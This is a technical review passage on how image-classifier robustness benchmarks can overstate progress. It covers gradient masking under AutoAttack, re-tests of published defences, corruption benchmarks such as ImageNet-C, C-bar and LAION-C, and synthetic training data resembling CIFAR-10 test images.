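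They also wrote that readers should be suspicious of a robustness claim if a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. RobustBench's automatic flag is based on the last of these symptoms. Readers should also be suspicious if a larger perturbation limit brings no more successes, or if the model keeps some accuracy against an attack with no limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine-read ballots, for example, a small network kept 16% accuracy against one multi-step attack at a limit of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image.

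Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these symptoms may not cover every case. Masking can also occur without an obviously broken component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in networks that are differentiable throughout, so RobustBench's requirement of non-zero gradients would not by itself exclude them.

### The re-tests of 2018 to 2020

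Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine uncertified defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, as robust to an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven had scored well because they hid their gradients. Six of these fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, fell to 55%. Plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion at about the same time, using an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at pairs of nearby points instead of computing them directly. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for the PixelDefend defence on CIFAR-10, and from 15%, 36% and 75% to below 1% for three ImageNet defences. Adversarial training again stayed close to 47%.

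Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test was much larger, covering 49 deterministic models from recent papers and several randomised ones. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, without being adjusted to the individual defence. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for eight.

Their results can also be used to calculate how far weak tests had distorted the ranking. Twenty-five of the models have published figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When these models are ranked by their AutoAttack results instead of their published figures, 96 of the 300 pairs change order (Kendall's tau of 0.36). The two models with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, rank 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack.

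Most of this disagreement comes from five models that weak tests had badly misplaced, and which fell by 23 to 40 points. Leaving them out raises tau to 0.83, so the other models kept roughly the same order. All five kept 57% to 71% accuracy when Croce and Hein ran APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 30% to 38% under the targeted version with the ratio loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later reported signs of gradient masking in two of them, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation.

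Weak attacks may be even less misleading for models not designed as defences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with a one-step and a multi-step gradient attack, and reached very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. Most of these models are general-purpose, so their makers had little reason to select them for high scores under attack.

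By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed defences were also testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail across the field. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If that is right, a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack will always miss some vulnerabilities.

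One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how much AutoAttack can miss. This defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the image changes very slightly. Its inventors intended this to make the gradients useless, and reported about 50% robust accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a network with this defence to 18.50%, the score that fell further when the RobustBench team restarted Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image and reduced a similar network's robust accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so adding the defence made the model weaker.

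### Masking that comes and goes with the random seed

The adversarial training method TRADES has no component designed to hide gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes produces masking anyway. They trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds, and compared a normal run with a masked one:

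| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who trusted PGD would choose the masked run, which looks four points better and is about ten points worse under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With the settings above, which include a weight of 3 on the robustness part of the training loss, 7 of 10 runs were masked. All runs were masked with a weight of 1 at every setting they tried, and at most one run in ten was masked with a weight of 6. Smaller batches of training images and larger learning rates made masking more likely.

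Their explanation concerns the attack used during training. TRADES searches for a change to the image that pushes the model's output away from its output on the unaltered image, then adjusts the weights to bring the two outputs closer together. The model can learn to defeat this search without becoming robust to other changes. In the masked run they followed closely, training accuracy on attacked images sometimes rose above accuracy on unaltered ones, so the attack was helping the model. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

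*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) had reported that TRADES does not suffer from masking and that PGD and AutoAttack perform equivalently on it. That can be true even if other TRADES runs show masking, since masking depends on the settings and on luck. AutoAttack exposes masking, mainly through Square Attack, so a masked run would not get an inflated score on RobustBench. But masking can still mislead researchers earlier, when they use PGD to choose a checkpoint or compare two versions of a method.

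### Diffusion purification under exact gradients

A purification defence cleans the image before classifying it. The diffusion version adds random noise to the input and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise over many small steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial change with it. Calculating exact gradients through all these steps takes a lot of computation, and early tests relied on approximations.

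The best-known example is DiffPure, with a published robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. A 2023 evaluation lowered the figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) uses a PGD attack with the full gradient and many random draws, and reports 45.83% on 512 test images from the same dataset, about 25 points below the published figure. More steps or more draws did not lower the accuracy further.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found PGD more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion-based purification defences. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) added a loss at intermediate purification steps and lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 points compared with the best earlier attacks.

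The standard shortcut, BPDA, also fails here if the attacker treats the purifier as if it did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) traces the failure to how much the purifier alters the image. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so ignoring them weakens the attack little, but diffusion changes the structure even of unattacked images. An evaluator could therefore use a recognised adaptive technique, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

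*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers with an attack that also controls for the random draws. The results indicate that these defences evade attacks mostly through randomness and do little to remove the adversarial change. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack from outside the ℓp family reduces the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, and presents a new purifier that holds up better against it. RobustBench excludes defences with random outputs, so the overestimated robustness of these purifiers inflated claims in papers but did not affect RobustBench rankings.

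### Checking the attacks

A re-test is valid only if the attack stays within the limit on how much it may change an image. The first version of the attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence exceeded that limit. It ran in several stages, and its code measured the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures given above come from the corrected version, in which the PGD attack saves its images to disk and a separate script tests them on the original model.

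Even a correct attack may have a weak implementation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models, with a budget of 2,000 passes through the network per image. They plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack and for an ideal attack, which consisted of the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. They scored each attack by comparing the areas above its curve and the ideal curve, so 100% means that no other attack found a smaller change for any image.

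The results are mostly reassuring about the core of AutoAttack. In the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted forms of APGD ranked first and second, with 97.6% and 97.5%. No single attack reached 100%, which supports combining several.

Different software libraries, however, gave very different results for the same attack. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in another library, which restarts the search five times by default and so uses up the budget. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1%, while a rewritten version that uses a different loss by default scored 97%. Some of these gaps come from the fixed budget and the search for the smallest change, neither of which applies on RobustBench. But readers cannot be sure how strong a test was if a paper reports only the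 name of the attack. RobustBench reduces this problem by running the same code on every model.

### The objection that AutoAttack is easy to detect

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) complained that the test is too strong, because changes of 8/255 are so conspicuous that a simple detector would stop nearly all of them in practice. They also argued that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to higher resolutions, where gradient-based attacks are even easier to detect.

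In one study, researchers attacked a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, used a Fourier transform to split the images into coarse and fine patterns, and trained a simple classifier to detect attacked images. AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image, but the detector caught all of them. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, the detector missed 53%, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet pictures attacked with AutoAttack, the detector missed 11% when they were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and 4% at 64 × 64.

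Their measure of success leaves out false alarms. Their published accuracy scores imply that this detector also flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 39% of clean ImageNet images at 64 × 64. On the 64 × 64 images, a version with access to the network's internal activations missed none of AutoAttack's images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

The bigger difficulty is that the network had no defence. A tiny change is enough to fool an undefended network, so DeepFool stops there, while AutoAttack does not minimise the change within its allowance. An adversarially trained model requires larger changes, so the contrast between the two attacks should shrink. Lorenz and colleagues did not test such a model, although RobustBench exists to rank them.

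They also did not adapt the attacks to the detector. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown how much that can matter. One of the thirteen defences they tested was a detector whose inventors claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks at the same limit of 8/255. It could detect PGD because PGD made the network abnormally confident in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that gave the image the same class scores as an ordinary picture of another class, and detection fell to 17% or less. When they also averaged over the detector's random noise, it fell to zero. A Fourier detector might hold up better, but its near-perfect record against unadapted attacks is no more reliable than the high scores of defences that later failed.

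Arithmetic partly explains the effect of resolution. An image with twice the width and height has four times as many colour values, so a fixed limit per value allows a change of twice the ℓ2 length, which gives a detector a larger change to find. RobustBench halves the limit to 4/255 for ImageNet. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller limits and still considered the changes excessive. Their doubt about whether the threat model resembles real attacks is reasonable, and the RobustBench team shares it.

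The experiment compares attacks on undefended networks and ranks no robust models, so it doesn't establish that CIFAR-10 rankings fail at higher resolution. Re-testing a defence with a stronger attack can't settle that question either, because the dataset stays the same. Settling it requires ranking a set of robust models on at least two datasets.

### Outside attacks on RobustBench entries

RobustBench tries to counter overfitting by openly inviting adaptive attacks, but these have so far changed few scores by much. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, evaluations other than AutoAttack have lowered the scores of only four of the 98 entries by about two points or more. In Croce and Hein's re-test, by contrast, 13 of 49 published figures fell by more than ten points. This difference is expected, because one team runs AutoAttack on every RobustBench model and the entry rules exclude randomised defences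 and those that run an optimisation loop.

Four in 98 is a minimum, because outsiders choose which models to attack. Their choices also affect the ranking, since a closely tested model can fall below one that researchers have ignored. Testing each of the top ten models with equal effort would remove most of this bias. But if Tramèr and colleagues are right that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, someone would have to design a separate attack for each model.

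## Corruption benchmarks rebuilt with different corruptions

Researchers can check a corruption benchmark by applying new corruptions to the same images and seeing whether the models' ranking changes. They can't check its scores by running a stronger attack, because the benchmark has no attacker.

### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. With 15 types of damage at five severities each, it has 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups:

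- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C uses the same 15 types.

Some types are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

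CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. RobustBench averages plain accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's error.

A variant called relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on undamaged images, so it measures only the accuracy lost to the damage. The two scores can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, which means it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images but loses slightly more accuracy to the damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

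"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C, because doing so would make models look more robust than they are. It allows training on other distortions and supplies four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

### Why leaving out the test corruptions is not enough

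Many methods that improve ImageNet-C scores rely on data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach. Researchers who follow the rule remove from training any alteration that also appears in the test.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed with a small experiment that networks can train on images very close to a test corruption without breaking the rule against training on the corruption itself. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single basic kind of alteration, and overlaid several random versions of it on every image. Then they tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric alterations, such as shifts, did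 much better than a network with ordinary training, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The likely reason is that several shifted copies of a picture, overlaid, look like a blurred picture.

### Measuring how close training comes to the test

To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption. They computed it in four steps:

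1. Train a classifier with ordinary augmentation only, and use the values in its last hidden layer as a numerical description of an image x, written f̂(x).
2. Describe an alteration t by the average change it causes in these values over 100 images: f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].
3. Average f over 100 random versions of the corruption to find its centre.
4. Draw 100,000 random alterations from the augmentation scheme and measure the distance from the centre to the nearest one.

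They call the result the *minimal sample distance* (MSD). With p_a for the augmentation scheme, p_c for the corruption and A for the alterations drawn from the scheme, the formula is

MSD(p_a, p_c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

where the expectation is over corruptions c drawn from p_c.

The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the errors poorly.

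They then trained networks on every subset of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. For each corruption type in CIFAR-10-C, they compared each scheme's distance from the corruption with the resulting error rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types. It was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90, and low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from image to image for their features to capture it well.

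Variety could also explain this correlation, because a scheme with many alterations is more likely to include one close to any given corruption, and its variety might help the network in other ways. To separate the two, a second experiment varied similarity to the test corruptions within one method, AugMix, which overlays chains of simple edits. AugMix normally produces about five million different alterations during training, but a fixed random set of about 1,000 worked equally well. A set of about 100 chosen for closeness to the test corruptions did better than full AugMix by at most around one percentage point. Choosing the most distant alterations instead worsened results by around five points.

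### ImageNet-C̄: different corruptions, equal difficulty

If similarity explains much of the gain, a method should lose some of its advantage on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They adapted 30 corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online and made ten severities of each, keeping the images recognisable to a person.

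Mintun and colleagues considered only sets of ten corruptions on which a network with ordinary training had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this restriction, a search for the corruptions most distant from ImageNet-C would have picked the hardest ones, because strong distortions tend to lie further away. They sampled 100,000 such sets, measured each set's distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. These include checkerboard patterns, sparkles, concentric sine waves and the rippling distortion of light seen through water. The team fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method scored, so it did not select corruptions to make particular methods score badly.

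The table shows the results for ResNet-50 networks. The last column compares each method's improvement over ordinary training on the two sets.

| Training method | What it does to training images | Error on ImageNet-C (rank) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (rank) | Gain on C → gain on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | Combines the two methods below | 41.0% (1) | 48.3% (1) | 17.1 → 9.4 |
| DeepAugment | Distorts a network's internal representation of the image | 46.6% (2) | 51.0% (2) | 11.5 → 6.7 |
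| ANT | Adds noise that another network learned to make harmful | 48.8% (3) | 53.9% (4) | 9.3 → 3.8 |
| AugMix | Overlays chains of simple edits | 49.2% (4) | 52.4% (3) | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% (5) | 56.6% (7) | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints the image in another style | 52.4% (6) | 55.8% (6) | 5.7 → 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | Applies edits chosen by an automatic search | 55.0% (7) | 55.7% (5) | 3.1 → 2.0 |
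| Ordinary training | Standard augmentation only | 58.1% (8) | 57.7% (8) | – |

*The ANT and DeepAugment rows use models released with the original papers, which had somewhat different training settings.*

Of the 28 pairs among the eight methods, four reverse order. AugMix overtakes ANT, AutoAugment overtakes Stylized-ImageNet, and both AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet overtake Patch Gaussian, which falls from fifth to seventh. Kendall's tau is (24 − 4) / 28, or about 0.71.

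Only two of the four reversals are well supported, and both involve Patch Gaussian. It beat Stylized-ImageNet by 3.1 points and AutoAugment by 5.7 on ImageNet-C, but lost to them by 0.8 and 0.9 on ImageNet-C̄. Those losses are about four standard errors over five training runs. In the other two reversals, ANT led AugMix by 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, less than the typical variation between AugMix training runs, and AutoAugment led Stylized-ImageNet by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-C̄.

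Patch Gaussian also fell behind AutoAugment on the CIFAR-10 version of the new set. It reduced the error rate from 42.9% to 9.0% on one unfamiliar kind of noise, but raised it from 42.9% to 59.5% on chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a poor lens produces.

### Models that do not depend on augmentation

The new set could simply be harder for strong models, even though the ordinary network performed equally well on both sets. Mintun and colleagues tested this on five models whose robustness comes mainly from something else, such as their architecture or training data.

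| Model | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |

Three of the five did better on the new set, one did about the same, and one did 1.1 points worse. All seven augmentation methods did worse, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. This supports the explanation that the augmentation methods had been fitted to ImageNet-C.

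Rankings change more when augmentation methods and comparison models are ranked together. DeepAugment with AugMix beats ResNeSt by 3.4 points on ImageNet-C and loses to it by 6.7 on ImageNet-C̄. Among all 13 models, 14 of the 78 pairs reverse order between the two benchmarks, for a tau of 0.64. Nine of these reversals are between an augmentation method and one of the five comparison models, and in all nine the augmentation method falls behind on ImageNet-C̄. A leaderboard of corruption robustness can therefore favour a whole family of methods, even if it ranks the members of that family fairly well.

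But much of the progress was real. Every method still beat ordinary training on the new corruptions, and AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination kept more than half of their gains. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to the variety of alterations these methods use. A wider variety is more likely to include an alteration that resembles a new corruption, and the ones that don't help do little harm.

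### A held-out set of corruption types

ImageNet-C has millions of images but only 15 types of corruption. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruption types to a test set. By this analogy, both sets are tiny, and researchers who tune an augmentation method need some corruption types for tuning and others held back for the final test. Collecting new photographs, as Recht and colleagues did, would not provide new corruption types.

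On ImageNet-C̄, a method's average gain can depend heavily on a single corruption type. About three quarters of Patch Gaussian's average gain of 1.1 points came from one kind of noise. If the ten types were a random sample of all possible corruptions, that gain would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and AugMix's gain of 5.3 points would have a standard error of 2.6. The types aren't a random sample, so these standard errors are only a rough guide, but testing on more images would not reduce them. Mintun and colleagues found that removing two of the ten types would leave AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian within 0.2 points of ordinary training.

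The mix of corruption types in a benchmark can also determine which method scores higher. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise gave a better overall score on CIFAR-10-C than adversarial training, although adversarial training was better on every kind of blur. A benchmark with more blurs and fewer noises could rank adversarial training higher.

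Mintun and colleagues argue that the four extra corruption types Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied do not make a good held-out set, because they closely resemble the original 15. Speckle noise, for instance, is another kind of noise, and Gaussian blur is another kind of blur. Researchers still use them as one. *BIRD* (2025), which studies how one network can pass robustness on to another, trained the first network on the 15 standard types and tested the second on the other four. Its results may show that robustness transfers to similar corruptions, but they are weaker evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar ones.

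### Corruptions that take account of distance

ImageNet-C applies most corruptions uniformly across the picture. In a real photograph, fog obscures distant objects more, and a moving camera blurs nearby objects more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, developed corruptions that include these effects. For ImageNet, which has no depth measurements, they used a neural network to estimate the distance to each part of the scene. Their fog multiplies the light reaching the camera from each part by exp(−βd), where d is its distance and β sets the thickness of the fog.

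The resulting set is ImageNet-3DCC. Three of its 12 corruptions do not use the scene's geometry: two kinds of camera noise and a reduction in the number of colours. Kar and colleagues matched the severities to those of ImageNet-C using a standard measure of image similarity. They also checked their focus effects against images made with professional editing software. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, although this network estimated surface orientation and did not classify images.

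Models from the existing leaderboards ranked similarly overall on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, which Kar and colleagues expected because the two benchmarks overlap. But on ImageNet-3DCC, ANT's lead over AugMix disappeared, and adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less than it had on ImageNet-C. Both changes match the results on ImageNet-C̄, where AugMix overtook ANT and the combination's advantage over ordinary training was 7.7 points smaller than on ImageNet-C. The two teams had different ideas of what a new corruption should be, but both found that some of the same gains were partly specific to ImageNet-C.

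### When file handling changes the result

Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some compression damage on top of the intended corruption. Researchers can avoid this by corrupting the original images in memory and passing them straight to the model. Ford and colleagues tested a network they had trained with Gaussian noise on both versions. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of images correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the released files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

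Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the results were:

| Training | Noise applied in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Advantage of noise training | 27.2 points | 3.7 points |

Compression changes the pattern of the noise only slightly, but it removed most of the benefit. The network was much more robust to the exact noise it saw in training than to a nearly identical version. The two networks stayed in the same order, but the gap between them shrank by more than 23 points, and a change that large could easily reverse the order of two networks with closer scores.

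*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that researchers had used slightly different processing steps for ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues applied all their corruptions in memory, so their scores can't be compared directly with scores from the released files. Patch Gaussian, which trains on the same kind of noise, might not have reached fifth place on those files.

The released ImageNet-C images are 224 × 224 pixels, the size that most models expect. Until May 2022, the RobustBench software enlarged them to 256 × 256 and then cropped them to the central 224 × 224, a common step for ordinary ImageNet photographs. This discarded nearly a quarter of each image and resampled the corrupted pixels. When Croce and colleagues removed the unnecessary step, the top two models on RobustBench's ImageNet corruption leaderboard swapped places, although neither the models nor the corruptions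 had changed.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Since 2021, large image models have increasingly trained on pictures collected from the web, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A model can therefore also become familiar with the test corruptions when its developers never add them to the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C corruptions. They did not measure how common these pictures are or retrain a model without them, so the search shows that models trained on the collection are exposed to similar corruptions, but not how much this exposure helps them.

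LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small stickers cut from unrelated images. The benchmark groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dogs, boats and chairs, to make the task manageable for human participants. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C differs from the web data by about 70 and ImageNet-C by about 40.

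Li, Klein and colleagues also treat the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is less familiar to models. That argument is weak, because the scores may be lower simply because LAION-C is harder. They deliberately set the highest severities so that either people or a current model could only guess. Mintun and colleagues had avoided this problem by making their new corruptions as difficult as the original ones. The models' rankings are more informative. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both.

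This is close to the agreement between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, but leaving out models below 60% removes many of the easiest pairs to rank, which probably lowers tau. The models also chose among 1,000 classes on ImageNet-C and only 16 on LAION-C, so the new distortions may not have caused all the reversals.

The results on individual distortions vary even more. A large BEiT-v2 and a base-size vision transformer have nearly equal averages on LAION-C, 47.7% and 47.1%. But BEiT-v2 scores 11.8% to the other model's 42.4% when geometric shapes cover the picture, and 43.8% to its 17.6% when stickers do. The average would be of little use to someone who needed a model that copes with partly hidden objects.

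LAION-C also provides evidence that recent progress is not due only to familiarity with ImageNet-C. The best model scored 67.5%, while the best of 19 human participants scored 55.2%, even though the models had probably never seen these distortions. However, some of the models may have used background clues instead of recognising the object, and the participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds.

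Some recent papers on augmentation report results on a second set of corruptions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives results on both the C and C̄ versions of three datasets, but its comparison with RobustBench uses only the original 15 types. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses both versions of the two CIFAR datasets but only the C version of ImageNet. RobustBench has no C̄ leaderboard, so researchers who want to claim a record there still have to optimise for the original types.

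Other researchers use only part of ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of images, used two of the 19 corruption types, Gaussian and shot noise, because only these reduced accuracy consistently across networks. It also left out the highest severity, where the corruption often hides the object.

Developers can train models on the new corruptions, just as they did on the old ones. To check that the six distortions in LAION-C left enough information in the pictures, Li, Klein and colleagues trained one of their models on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undamaged images fell by only 0.6 points. A developer who did this without disclosing it would take first place by about 20 points, and the small drop on undamaged images would be hard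 to notice.

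## Synthetic training data that resembles the test set

Networks that train on distortions close to those in ImageNet-C do better on ImageNet-C than on other corruptions. There is a similar suspicion about the CIFAR-10 adversarial robustness leaderboards, where the leading models train on millions of synthetic images, many of them very similar to test images. Whether this inflates the scores depends on how the similarity arose.

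### How generated images raised robust accuracy

Adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers at first added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. One WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% robust accuracy with the extra photographs and 57.14% without them. The collection is no longer available because it contained offensive images.

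*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with generated images. It used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, labeled the output with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model, EDM. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) combined the output of three generators and trained the larger network that still leads RobustBench.

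| Source of generated images | Number | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% |
| Older diffusion model (Gowal and colleagues) | 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.58% |
| Same | 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.54% |
| Same | 5 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 67.92% |
| Same | 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
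| Three generators (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

*CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.*

The number of images doesn't explain all of these gains, because the runs with more images also lasted longer. Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with one million images and for 2,000 epochs with 50 million. But a good generator can replace a lot of real data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it scored 71.7%.

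RobustBench has a column for extra training data, and Croce and colleagues listed an early model of this kind as using none, with a note about the synthetic images. The label is fair in that the generator needed no outside photographs. But one model with this label may have been trained on one million images and another on 300 million. Many entries also depend on the same images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses the sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images that Wang and colleagues released, so any peculiarity of those sets would affect many models at once.

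The gain depends heavily on the dataset. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments with a WideResNet-28-10, generated images added 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and 4.1 on a set of house-number photographs, but only 0.9 on ImageNet. ImageNet already has 1.2 million training images, and they are larger, more varied and therefore harder to imitate. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also describe earlier improvements on ImageNet as limited in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. A recipe can therefore rank higher on CIFAR-10 because it uses generated images but gain much less from them on ImageNet, even if its CIFAR-10 score is valid.

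### The case that the scores are inflated

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that the scores are inflated. They compared generated images with test images by their features, the numerical descriptions that a neural network computes from a picture, and reported three findings:

- The synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
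- The test images on which robustness improves most are those with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the most similar 1%, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that models effectively train on near-duplicates of test images, which they call an "Implicit Information Advantage", and that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises. They attribute the similarity to random sampling, since a generator that draws enough images will produce some that resemble any given test image, and they don't accuse anyone of feeding test images to the generator.

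That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion. A large random sample would also contain close matches for new photographs, and if a model is robust on new photographs, its score is valid.

### Leakage and coverage

Training images can be close to test images because of leakage or coverage. *Leakage* means that the training data contain information about the particular 10,000 images in the test set, which inflates the score. *Coverage*, which more data are supposed to provide, means that the training data span the whole range of images of that kind, so any new image has close neighbours among them.

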